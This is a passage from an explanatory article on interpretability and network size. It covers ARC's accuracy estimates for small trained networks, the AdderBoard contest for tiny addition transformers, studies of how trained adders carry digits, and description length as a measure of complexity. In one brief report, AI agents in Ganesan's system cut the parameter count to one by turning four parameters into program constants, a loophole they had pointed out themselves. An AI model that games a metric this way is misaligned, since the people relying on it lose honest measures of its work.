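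| Surprise left in the accuracy | about 0 |
| **Total** | **about 40** |

Rescaling and deduction add no bits to the total because they would work for any weights. Four of the 40 bits look avoidable. For example, when x₀ is positive and only the up neuron is active, the multipliers are u·p and u, so which one is larger depends on whether p is below 1, and the 14 checks already establish that. The same reasoning applies to the other three regions, bringing the total for the same network to about 36.

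ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation that went into selecting it, also measured in bits. Roughly, each time training halves the set of candidate networks, that counts as one bit. Nobody has measured this amount for the ten-parameter network. Storing the ten weights at a common precision of 32 bits each would take 320 bits, which is an upper limit, but the true figure could be far lower. ARC argues that training probably had to make the multipliers nearly equal, which accounts for more than half of the 40 bits. That is plausible, but it makes "full understanding" partly a judgement about training.

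By the same accounting, going through the regions one at a time stops working as networks grow, because the number of regions can increase exponentially with the number of steps. For a long enough input list, describing every region would take far more bits than the weights the description was meant to explain, and checking the description would take far more computation than sampling.

### Thirty-two parameters

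The middle network takes three numbers as input and has four hidden neurons. It is already too deep for ARC to accept a region-by-region check as an adequate explanation. But its weights have several approximate symmetries, so one calculation can replace several similar ones. ARC made two mechanistic estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation.

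An estimate for a single network could be right by chance, so the researchers added random noise to the weights, applied their method to many of the resulting networks, and averaged the squared error. Their method was roughly as efficient as sampling. They are less sure whether the explanation also counts as a full understanding when measured in bits.

The analysis also led to a better hand-built network, which ARC credits to correspondence with Michael Sklar. It is wrong on about 1 list in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 67 for the trained network. But the reason to think anyone understands the trained network is ARC's estimates for it, not the hand-built network's accuracy, which would have been the same even if those estimates had been far off.

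### Running maxima in the largest network

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive almost nothing from the rest of the network. Neurons 2 and 4 form one such group. After rescaling, and with small weights rounded to zero, they follow the rule

n₂(t+1) = ReLU(n₂(t) + n₄(t))

n₄(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − n₂(t) − n₄(t)).

Let m(t) be the sum n₂(t) + n₄(t), which is never negative. Neuron 2 simply takes over the old sum. Neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x(t) − m(t)), the amount by which the new number exceeds the old sum, or zero if it doesn't. Adding the two gives

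m(t+1) = max(m(t), x(t)).

Since m starts at zero, the sum of the two neurons is always the largest number read so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Neuron 2 holds this running maximum with a delay of one step, and neuron 4 holds the latest increase.

Neurons 6 and 7 subtract the new number from these quantities:

n₇(t+1) = ReLU(n₂(t) + n₄(t) − x(t))

n₆(t+1) = ReLU(n₂(t) − x(t))

Because ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, neuron 7 equals the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same with the delayed maximum, which doesn't yet include the previous number, so it equals the maximum of everything except the previous number, minus the latest number. ARC calls this kind of quantity a leave-one-out maximum.

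Neuron 1 goes back one place further:

n₁(t+1) = ReLU(n₂(t) + n₄(t) + n₆(t) − n₇(t) − x(t))

Neurons 2 and 4 supply the running maximum, and subtracting neuron 7 cancels it. The remaining term is the leave-one-out maximum from neuron 6, carried forward one step. Neuron 1 therefore leaves out the number that came two places before the latest one.

These quantities are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The table shows the five neurons' values, calculated with rounded weights, as the network processes 0.3, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8.

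| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

After the last number, neuron 7 is positive, so 0.8 is not the largest number so far. Neuron 1 is zero, so no number except 1.2 exceeds 0.8. Therefore, 0.8 is the second-largest so far. A full solution needs more than this, because the two largest numbers can be anywhere in the list and a later number can displace either of them.

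ARC's 22-neuron design extends the idea to all ten leave-one-out maxima, one for each place in the list.

### Why the sizes are hard to compare

By the formula, the hand-built network has 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 weights for 22 hidden neurons and ten numbers, against 432 for the trained network. The hand-built network may need the extra weights to reach its higher accuracy, so the counts alone don't show that training found a more efficient method. A fair comparison would require a version of the hand-built design trimmed until its accuracy fell to 95.3%, or a trained network that reached 99%.

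The figure of 726 also includes weights that are zero. With rounded weights, the five neurons derived above have 15 non-zero incoming weights out of a possible 85. If the 22-neuron design is similarly sparse, counting only non-zero weights would give a much lower count, perhaps below the trained network's 432.

Accuracy may not be the right quantity to hold equal when comparing hand-built and trained networks. ARC trained its networks, with a small amount of weight decay, to minimise a loss that is lower when the network is more confident in the right answer. Multiplying all of C by ten would change this loss without changing any answers. A hand-built network can therefore have better accuracy but a worse loss, so the trained network's extra errors don't necessarily mean that training did a poor job of minimising the loss.

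The two-number case has none of these complications. Both networks have ten nonzero weights and the hand-built one is exact, so the trained network's rare errors come from where training stopped, not from a lack of parameters.

### What is missing from the explanation

The 22-neuron design lacks counterparts for most of the trained network's neurons, and ARC gives two further reasons not to claim it understands the network. The derivation covers five neurons with few strong connections, while most of the other eleven are densely connected. It also rounds the weights without working out how the rounding affects the answers. The rounding matters more with each neuron added. The formula for neuron 1 depends on the formulas for four others, so their errors carry into it, and the network applies the same weights ten times.

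As a result, nobody can yet use the explanation to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy well. ARC has issued a public challenge to estimate the accuracy mechanistically from the network's weights, with as little squared error as random sampling achieves using the same amount of computation. The error is averaged over noisy copies of the network or over networks trained from different random starts. Sampling is hard to beat because the network takes so little computation to run. One list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand lists take about 2.9 million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC says success would be a major research breakthrough.

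An estimate of this kind carries no guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) instead use an account of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, without running it on every possible input. The proof holds even if the account is incomplete, because they assume the worst case for anything the account leaves out. A poor understanding therefore leads to either a long proof or a weak guarantee.

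A 2024 write-up from the Alignment Research Center estimates the accuracy of a small attention model on a related task, finding the largest of several numbers. The estimate can use assumptions that a proof would not allow. The method starts from the last item in the list and estimates the likely spread of the attention scores, then of the attention proportions, and finally of the output scores. At each stage it divides the possible values into about ten equally likely slices and keeps the average of each.

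According to *ARC formal verification*, a set of personal notes on this work, such a calculation takes much less computation than running the model on every input if certain quantities are assumed to vary independently. The notes also say that ARC doubts that provable guarantees can scale to large networks, and puts more hope in arguments that new information could overturn. The 432-parameter network gives some idea of why. A proof would have to allow for the worst case from eleven poorly understood neurons at each of ten steps, and the guarantee could easily be too weak to be useful. An estimate can be based on the assumption that many of the small effects cancel, but it will be wrong if they don't.

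### Attempts since the release

Several people worked on the puzzle in the comments on ARC's post. One reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that most of their input from the hidden state can be predicted from the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This fits ARC's derivation, because a leave-one-out maximum equals the second-largest number when the largest is left out and the largest number otherwise. The reader's formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, though only about 95% for some subsets, and it also covered neuron 8, which ARC's derivation does not. The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern.

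When Martin Keane set every number in the list to zero except the two largest, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. So its errors come from the influence of the other eight numbers, and an explanation that considers only the two largest would wrongly predict that the network makes no errors. Keane also found that almost every ablation badly damaged accuracy. This counts against the trained network being mostly redundant copies, although it doesn't rule out a smaller network that works differently.

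According to Keane, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the angle it has reached encodes the position of a number. A shift about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. ARC replied by asking whether he could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs.

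Keane next worked out which neurons are active at each moment. Once these are known, each ReLU can be replaced with either its input or zero, which makes the whole run a linear calculation that standard methods can analyse. The pattern of active neurons was quite stable after a large number arrived. But the calculation differs for each combination of positions for the two largest numbers, and a list of ten has 90 such combinations. This looks like a more manageable version of the region-by-region check, but it has the same weakness, because the explanation is long and must still include the effect of the other eight numbers.

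In mid-2026, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, wrote that he recalled no specific effort on these models in the previous six months outside the comments. He called the progress in the comments "fairly marginal" and judged the challenge not much closer to being met. His assessment excluded ARC's other research, which might eventually help.

That research has had clearer success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied feedforward networks with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, each neuron's average activity, how pairs of neurons vary together and, if necessary, finer corrections for departures from a bell curve. It does this without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers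 of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which random samples seldom include.

The method relies on width, because a sum of many small random contributions is close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error shrinks with powers of the number of layers divided by the width. In their main test, that ratio is 4/256, or about 0.016. The 432-parameter network applies 16 neurons ten times in a row, so the comparable ratio is 10/16, or about 0.6. At that ratio, the corrections to the bell curve would shrink slowly even if the weights were random, but they are not random, and the network reuses them at every step.

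*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the result, compares the larger project to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step, extending the method to trained networks, should be much harder. ARC has since developed estimates that are competitive with sampling for other random problems, described in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, and has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

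The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan for trained networks, which is to monitor training, detect structure as training adds it, and pass that structure to the estimator as advice. If this worked on the 432-parameter network, the estimator could predict the 95.3% without anyone working out what the other eleven neurons do.

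## Ten-digit addition: the smallest hand-set and trained transformers

ARC's hand-built network for ten numbers has more parameters than its trained counterpart. The reverse is true of the smallest known networks for ten-digit addition. In April 2026, the smallest hand-set transformer on a public leaderboard had 10 parameters, and the smallest trained one had 62.

The leaderboard is AdderBoard, a contest that the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains. More than twenty people have entered, so the hand-set and trained sizes both reflect much more competition than in the earlier cases. But entrants compete on size, and most of the hand-set networks were not meant to explain any particular trained one.

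### The contest and its records

Each network reads two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999 as a sequence of tokens, the symbols a transformer reads and writes (here mostly single digits). It writes the sum one token at a time, reading back what it has written before choosing the next token. To qualify, a network must get at least 99% of the sums exactly right on a test of 10 edge cases and 10,000 random pairs. It must also contain at least one attention layer, and the program that runs it must be generic, so code outside the network can't pair up digits or remember a carry.

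Contestants can train a network with any general-purpose learning algorithm or set its weights by hand, and the leaderboard has a separate table for each. The leaderboard grew out of a test in which Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could for ten-digit addition. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. In late February 2026, commenters on *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (ks2048, 2026), a discussion thread, were comparing a 311-parameter trained network with a 36-parameter hand-coded one. By mid-April the records were 62 parameters for trained networks and 10 for hand-coded ones.

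The hand-coded record may since have fallen from 10 parameters to 5. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system in which AI agents propose solutions and separate programs check them. Working from the contest rules, one agent designed a 5-parameter network in eight minutes, setting every weight without training. The network passed all 10,010 tests with each of three random seeds, and Ganesan submitted it to AdderBoard. He gives the previous best as 10 under a strict count and also mentions a disputed claim of 6.

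There is also a rival claim to the record for the smallest trained network. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) reports a 57-parameter network, dated March, that also passed all 10,010 tests. The April table lists him at 67 parameters, behind another contestant's 62. The 57-parameter result is therefore self-reported, although he has published the network, the seed and the commands for retraining and testing it. On the project's code page, where he goes by evindor, he calls the write-up a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper".

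Passing every test doesn't prove that a network always adds correctly. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs, and 10,000 random successes only make an error rate above about 3 in 10,000 unlikely. A network can also meet the 99% bar with a shortcut that fails on the hardest sums, where a carry has to cross several columns that each add up to 9, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. Runs of such columns are uncommon in random sums, so a network that could pass a carry through two of them, but never three, would fail only about 0.3% of the time.

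### Adding everything into one number

Alex Litzenberger's 36-parameter network, described in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, was the smallest hand-coded one in February. It computes the whole sum as a single quantity, then writes the digits one by one. It takes two numbers, each padded with zeros to ten digits, and gives an eleven-digit answer, all with the most significant digit first. A start marker comes before the first number, the plus sign before the second and the equals sign before the answer, so the markers are eleven positions apart.

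To line up the digits, the network needs each one's place value. It gets this from ALiBi, a form of attention that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between two positions. Litzenberger lowers the score by the natural logarithm of 10 for every position. Because attention weights are proportional to e raised to the power of the score, the weight falls tenfold at each step. One attention head uses this to attend to earlier markers. The first digit after a marker receives a signal ten times as strong as the second digit's and a hundred times as strong as the third's, matching the ratios between their place values. The signal from the previous marker is weaker by a factor of 10¹¹ and hardly interferes.

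Ordinary attention would break the pattern because its weights must add up to one. If a head could attend to only one marker, that marker would get the full weight at any distance. Litzenberger uses a variant called softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator so that the weights can add up to less than one. He also lowers the scores by 30, which makes the added 1 much larger than the rest of the denominator and keeps the tenfold decay almost exact.

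Neurons in the next layer compute ReLU(u)·v, so they can multiply each digit by its place value. A head in the second attention layer then averages these products by giving every position equal weight. The network needs their sum, but it has no easy way to multiply by the number of positions, N. Instead, another head supplies 1/N, and the network multiplies the candidate digits by 1/N before comparing them with the average. This doesn't change the result of the comparison, so the example below omits the factor.

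Place values after the equals sign are negative, so each digit the network writes is subtracted from the total, leaving the part of the sum it still has to write. The network scores each candidate digit k as the negative of the distance between this remainder and (k + 0.5) × the current place value.

Take 47 + 38, with a three-digit answer. The total after the equals sign is 40 + 7 + 30 + 8 = 85.

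| Place value | Remainder | Distances for the closest candidates | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 35 for 0, 65 for 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 85 | 0 for 8, 10 for 7 and for 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 for 4 and for 5 | 5, once the tie is broken |

The added 0.5 makes the network round down. Any remainder between 80 and 90 is closer to 85 than to 75 or 95, so the network writes an 8. The added 0.5 also causes the tie in the last row, and Litzenberger notes that the last position needs rounding up. The same tie happens at an earlier digit when every digit after it is zero, as in 42 + 38 = 80. Adding half a unit to the total would break every such tie.

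Papailiopoulos lists three things a network must do to add: line up the digits, add each pair, and pass carries along. Litzenberger's network has no separate step for carrying. In the example, 7 and 8 add 15 to the total, so the extra ten is already included when the network chooses the tens digit. This method needs high precision because a single internal number has to hold an eleven-digit sum, and standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. Near ten billion, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1,024 apart, so the network could not distinguish most sums from their neighbours. Litzenberger therefore uses 64-bit arithmetic.

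### Reading the carry from the answer

The 5-parameter network has a carry step and never needs to hold a large number. It reads and writes the least significant digit first. A fixed wave that repeats every eleven positions marks the columns, so an attention head can find the digits in each column.

One head averages the two digits in the current column, and the network doubles the result to get their sum. Another head looks at the previous column, which by now contains two input digits and the answer digit that the network has just written. If the input digits add up to s and the answer digit is o, the head produces (s − o)/3. This is enough to recover the carry, because

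s − o = 10 × (carry out of the column) − (carry into the column).

The difference is therefore 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. A sigmoid gate, a smooth version of an on–off switch, turns on when (s − o)/3 is above 1.5. The network adds the carry to the current column's sum and gives each candidate digit k the score

cos(2π(sum + carry − k)/10).

This is the scoring rule from modular addition, with ten points on the circle and one frequency. It drops the ten from a sum like 15 automatically. For 47 + 38, the network writes 5, 8 and 0, which is 085 in reverse:

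| Column | Sum of the pair | s − o in the previous column | Carry | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 + 8 = 15 | 0 (padding) | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 4 + 3 = 7 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 = 0 | 7 − 8 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five parameters follow from the design. One is the angle between neighbouring digits, one doubles the average, and one is the threshold for a carry. The other two only need to be large enough to make the attention and the carry gate sharp.

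### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts each stored number once, even if the network uses it in several places (weight tying). It counts learned position encodings but not fixed ones, such as the wave in the 5-parameter network.

Litzenberger gives several counts for his own design. The table also includes a more compressed version from his code, *TinyAdder*.

| Parameters | What he counts |
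|---|---|
| 95 | Every non-zero weight |
| 36 | As above, but direct copies are free and a value sent to several places counts once |
| 9 (compressed version) | Each distinct stored number once, with the list of digits generated by a free command |

He says that what counts as a parameter is a matter of opinion. He thinks zeros should not count, and is less sure about identity matrices, which copy their input unchanged. He admits that the 9-parameter version stretches the rules, and says that counting only distinct numbers while leaving generated lists uncounted can make a network look "almost arbitrarily small". He also says the ALiBi slope should arguably count. The count of 36 excludes it, although the design depends on the tenfold decay it produces.

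Zarechnev's count of 57 depends just as much on the counting rules. Including the ten values he fixed before training, mostly zeros, gives 67. The network also uses one grid of ten weights for three purposes, three normalisation steps share five weights, and two parts of the attention head share most of their weights. Counting a separate copy for each use would raise the 57 to at least 98.

A size contest can easily reward relabelling parameters instead of shrinking the network. In a later session, Ganesan's agents "reached" one parameter in two and a half minutes by turning the other four into constants in the program. The network still needed the same five numbers, and a stricter counter put the total back at five. The agents had pointed out this loophole themselves when asked what a reviewer might object to.

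A rival contest closes some of these gaps. According to Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, the parameter count includes frozen weights and most stored tables of fixed numbers, though tied weights still count only once. Neither contest counts the precision of the weights, so a design can also use fewer parameters by storing more information in the digits of each weight.

These conventions make sizes hard to compare across contests, but they can't explain most of the gap between AdderBoard's two tables, because both follow the same rules.

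### Whether training could find the small designs

The organisers say hand-coded networks can be much smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to discover them. This is at least partly right. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu started from a design worked out by hand, then trained a network based on the same idea. The design replaces attention with the kind of convolution used in image networks, covering three columns with weights in the proportions 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Five ReLU neurons would then compute the digit and the carry, and the whole design would need around ten parameters.

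Liu explains that weights with such different sizes are hard to learn, and that ReLU neurons can get stuck at zero during training. The first-layer weights in his trained 181-parameter network nevertheless ended up in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, and were similar for the two digits in each column, as the design required. So training reproduced the design's central idea, but in a much larger network. The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra size was necessary, because 181 is just a size that worked.

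Other evidence suggests that the record for the smallest trained network depends heavily on how people train. Several researchers had observed a sharp drop in accuracy below about 800 parameters, which the leaderboard still mentions. Within weeks, contestants had trained networks less than a tenth of that size. They tied more weights together, compressed larger trained networks, and trained networks further on the sums they still got wrong.

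Zarechnev's biggest improvement came from changing the training examples. Random examples contain few long chains of carries, so he made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries and then gradually reduced the share to zero. With an earlier schedule and a 75-parameter network, about one in ten random starts had succeeded. With the new schedule and 74 parameters, all three succeeded. Three runs are too few to establish the 100% success rate he claims, and he lists only one successful seed for the 57-parameter network. But three successes out of three would be unlikely at the old rate, and removing one parameter probably doesn't explain the improvement, so a network that seems too small to learn may only need better examples.

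Failed training runs are therefore weak evidence that a task needs a certain size. Zarechnev concluded that detecting carries requires two hidden neurons, because his networks with one reached only 60% accuracy on individual tokens. Ganesan's network detects carries with a single gate, which shows that addition can work that way. But it uses a different activation function and layout, so it doesn't show that Zarechnev's network could have learned with one neuron.

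Zarechnev also found that some ways of saving parameters failed in larger networks but worked in smaller ones. Forcing the output of attention through a single channel gave 0.08% accuracy in a 170-parameter network but worked in a 74-parameter one. Two grids of weights in a trained network looked so different that replacing them with one shared grid seemed hopeless, but training with a shared grid led to a different solution. A trained network's weights can therefore be a poor guide to what a smaller network could learn.

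The size of the gap also depends on the smallest solution known at the time. Zarechnev assumed that representing addition takes at least 36 to 40 parameters, and calculated that his network was 1.43 times as large as that minimum. But 36 was only an upper limit on the minimum. By mid-April there was a 10-parameter design, which made the same trained network 5.7 times as large as the smallest known solution. Compared with Ganesan's five-parameter design, it is more than 11 times as large.

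The direct test would be to train the architecture of a record hand-coded network many times from random weights, using a good set of examples. Nobody appears to have published such a test. When a commenter in the February discussion asked whether anyone had tried it with the 36-parameter architecture, Litzenberger answered that the design requires 64-bit arithmetic, which makes it a poor fit for gradient descent. He also expects its very large output scores to make training unstable. These objections apply much less to Ganesan's network, which works with small numbers, although its sharp carry gate could still leave gradient descent with little gradient to follow.

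Contestants have trained parts of hand-built designs. Zarechnev's model rotates attention by one learned angle, a method he borrowed from a 40-parameter hand-coded network. This cut 11 parameters, and gradient descent trained it without trouble. A useful next step would be to start training from the hand-set weights with increasing amounts of noise added. If training could repair small disturbances but never found the solution from a random start, the solution would be hard to reach rather than hard to keep.

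### How trained networks handle the carry

The most detailed study of a trained adder predates the contest. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The model writes the most significant digit first, so it has to predict carries from columns whose answers it hasn't written yet.

According to their account, the network works out a middle digit from three columns. To find the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry. A second head checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry by itself or adds up to 9, in which case it would pass on a carry from below. A third checks whether the tens column produces a carry. The layer after attention then combines these results, which have 60 possible combinations (ten digits, three states of the hundreds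 column and two of the tens column).

Quirke and Barez tested the heads by overwriting each one's output with its average. On sums without carries, the loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they overwrote the head that adds digits, but only to 0.08 for either of the others. Their account also predicts failure on sums like 445 + 555. There, the carry from the ones column has to cross two columns that each add up to 9, and a network that uses only three columns can't track it. The trained network did badly on these sums.

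That prediction is good evidence, because an account that matched only the correct answers could easily have missed it. The account is still incomplete, because Quirke and Barez had not tested the table of 60 combinations experimentally or worked out the better method that the network uses for the first two digits of the answer. They wrote the algorithm as pseudocode, which is precise enough to predict mistakes but doesn't specify the weights. If the network used this algorithm for every digit, it would get about 1.4% of random five-digit sums wrong.

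Liu's hand-worked design misses the same carries, since it also looks at three columns. He estimated its accuracy at 99.5%, which is about right for a single digit. Ten-digit sums have more places for such a carry to occur, so the design would get about 3.6% of random pairs wrong and miss the contest's 99% accuracy threshold.

A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), describes how later models handle long chains of carries. They classify each column as certain to carry, certain not to, or undecided because its digits sum to 9. They then use lower columns to settle the undecided ones over several tokens, finishing by the equals sign. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a different arrangement in two-layer models that don't write their answers token by token. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, attention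 in the second layer decides which columns need a carry, and the final layer adds the carry.

These trained networks split up addition in much the same way as some hand-set designs. For example, a theoretical construction in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) uses one head to add digits without carries and another to handle the carry. But this split is natural for addition, and sharing it doesn't establish that the parts work alike inside.

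There is much less evidence for the small networks on AdderBoard. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*, an interactive page about Zarechnev's 67-parameter network, explains that digits lie along an arc of a circle and that attention averages the two digits in a column. The height of the average shows their sum, and two hidden neurons detect whether the sum is at least 10. The averaging resembles a step in Ganesan's network. But a network built from this description alone would miss every carry that passes through a column adding up to 9, and would get about 35% of random ten-digit sums wrong. The trained network got all 10,010 of its tests right, so it must also do something that this description leaves out.

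Zarechnev's account of how his trained networks handle carries is inconsistent. He writes that a one-layer network has to work out carries from the input digits because it hasn't yet written the earlier answer digits that could pass them along. But his networks write the ones digit first, so the answer digit from the previous column is always available. He later says that the 57-parameter network does pass carries along through its answers, and presents this as a different mechanism from the one in the 67-parameter network. Nobody has shown by ablation or substitution that either network uses a hand-built mechanism.

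Changing a digit the network has already written could separate the two possibilities. After a network has written the 5 and the 8 for 47 + 38, a researcher could overwrite the 8 with a 0 and let the network continue. Ganesan's network would compute s − o = 7 for the tens column, incorrectly treat this as a carry, and write 1 in the hundreds place. A network that computed carries from the input digits alone would still write 0.

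## Counting bits instead of parameters

The addition contests compare networks by counting stored numbers, and their rules differ mainly in which numbers they count. But one number with enough digits can encode an entire dataset, while a trained network can contain millions of numbers that barely affect its output. A parameter count can therefore understate or overstate how complicated a network is.

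### One number that holds a dataset

In *One parameter is always enough* (2018), Steven Piantadosi gave an equation with a single adjustable number that can fit any scatter plot, and used it to draw an elephant. But the user has to choose the number with extreme precision, as Mother Jones pointed out in *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018).

A simpler version of the trick works with ordinary decimals. Suppose the data are 0.62, 0.05 and 0.91. Writing their digits one after another gives the single number 0.620591, whose first two digits after the decimal point give the first value. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.0591, which gives the second value in the same way. Doing this again leaves 0.91, the third value. These steps are the same for every dataset, so the single number holds all the information.

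Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, works through the same trick in binary. Fifty values at 8 bits each need a parameter with 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, and a thousand values need about 2,400 digits. He then replaces the multiplying and dropping with a smooth formula:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here α is the parameter, x is a value's place in the list and τ is the number of bits per value. With suitable choices of α, the formula reproduces drawings of animals, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" and small colour photographs. It stores these data without compressing them, so it has learned nothing from them and can't predict a value that α doesn't encode.

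An ordinary weight can't hold nearly this much, because computers usually store it in 32 bits or fewer. Even so, a weight of exactly 1 and a weight of 0.7310586 count as one parameter each, although the second takes far more information to write down.

With large trained networks, it is easy to make the opposite error and count parameters that hardly matter. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment by Aghajanyan and colleagues on RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. Adapting the model to a new task normally means adjusting all of them, but adjusting 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full adjustment. This shows how little the new task added to what the model had already learned, but it doesn't show that the model itself would fit into 200 numbers.

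### A message in two parts

Description length avoids both errors by counting bits. Imagine sending a dataset to someone who can run neural networks but has not seen the data. You first send a network, then send the data in a code based on the network's predictions. The length of the whole message is

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network (the hypothesis) and |D:H| is the number of bits needed for the data once the receiver has the network. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is to choose the network that makes this total as small as possible.

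Ordinary training already minimises the second part. If the network gave probability q to the symbol that came next, an efficient code uses −log₂ q bits for that symbol. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, none for 1, and infinitely many for 0. Apart from the choice of units, the total is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for networks that predict the next item in a sequence.

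Adding |H| removes the advantage of memorizing. A network that stores the whole dataset makes |D:H| very small, but the stored data add to |H|. Boué's α would need at least 400 bits to store 400 bits of data.

Computing |H| requires a code for weights. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) write each weight as a fraction, encoded as a sign bit followed by codes for the numerator and the denominator. The code for a whole number is a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The leading 1s let the receiver work out where the number ends.

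| Weight | As a fraction | Sign | Numerator | Denominator | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 1 | 23 | 33 | 57 |

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights 0.1 and 0.02234 to show how the fraction code differs from the usual penalties on complexity. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Both are smaller for 0.02234 than for 0.1, and much larger for 127. Under the fraction code, 0.02234 takes the most bits of the three, because a small weight can still carry a lot of information in its digits.

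This use of bits differs from ARC's surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation leaves to chance rather than the network's length in bits.

### An exact counter and 3,360 trained ones

Lan and colleagues used description length to ask why trained networks so often miss solutions that people can write down. Their task used a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. This language, usually written aⁿbⁿ, contains strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol.

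They built a golden network for this task, meaning one known to solve it exactly. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) whose weights they set by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a separate memory. Its gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control how much it writes to the memory, keeps in it and reads from it.

The golden network's memory holds three numbers. Two stay at 1 after the network reads the start marker. The third goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, so it counts the a's not yet matched by a b. Biases of 127 hold the writing and keeping gates fully open. The reading gate lets through only the number that goes with the latest symbol. After a b, that number is the count. A final layer turns the result into probabilities.

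In the training strings, another a follows with probability 0.7 until the b's begin. On aabb, the golden network therefore runs as follows:

| Symbol read | Count | Prediction for the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | a 70%, end 30% |
| a | 1 | a 70%, b 30% |
| a | 2 | a 70%, b 30% |
| b | 1 | b 100% |
| b | 0 | End 100% |

Where the correct probability is zero, the network gives a tiny one, at most about 0.00006. Lan and colleagues tested the network on every n up to 1,500 and found no errors, and they say it can be shown correct for any n.

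They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalty and the methods for preventing overfitting (fitting accidents in the training examples). The best network was trained on strings up to n = 21. It handled every string up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Over all n up to 1,500, it got 77.3% of the fully predictable symbols right.

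One of the trained network's three memory values rises and falls like the hand-built counter, but it doesn't reach 73 when it should and drops slightly below zero near the end. Lan and colleagues couldn't determine what the other two values do. So the trained network has a rough counterpart to the main part of the golden network, and the flaw in that counterpart is consistent with the way the trained network fails.

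Next, they used different objectives to score and compare the two networks and the best network trained without a penalty or early stopping (halting training when performance on separate examples stops improving). The table gives the lowest (best) score they found near each network, with the L1 and L2 penalties multiplied by 0.1.

| Objective | Golden network | Best trained network | Best without early stopping |
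|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

On cross-entropy alone, the golden network scores slightly worse than a network with only 65% accuracy on the test. In any finite sample, some string lengths are overrepresented by chance. The golden network uses the true probabilities, so a network that fits the sample's frequencies instead can achieve a lower loss.

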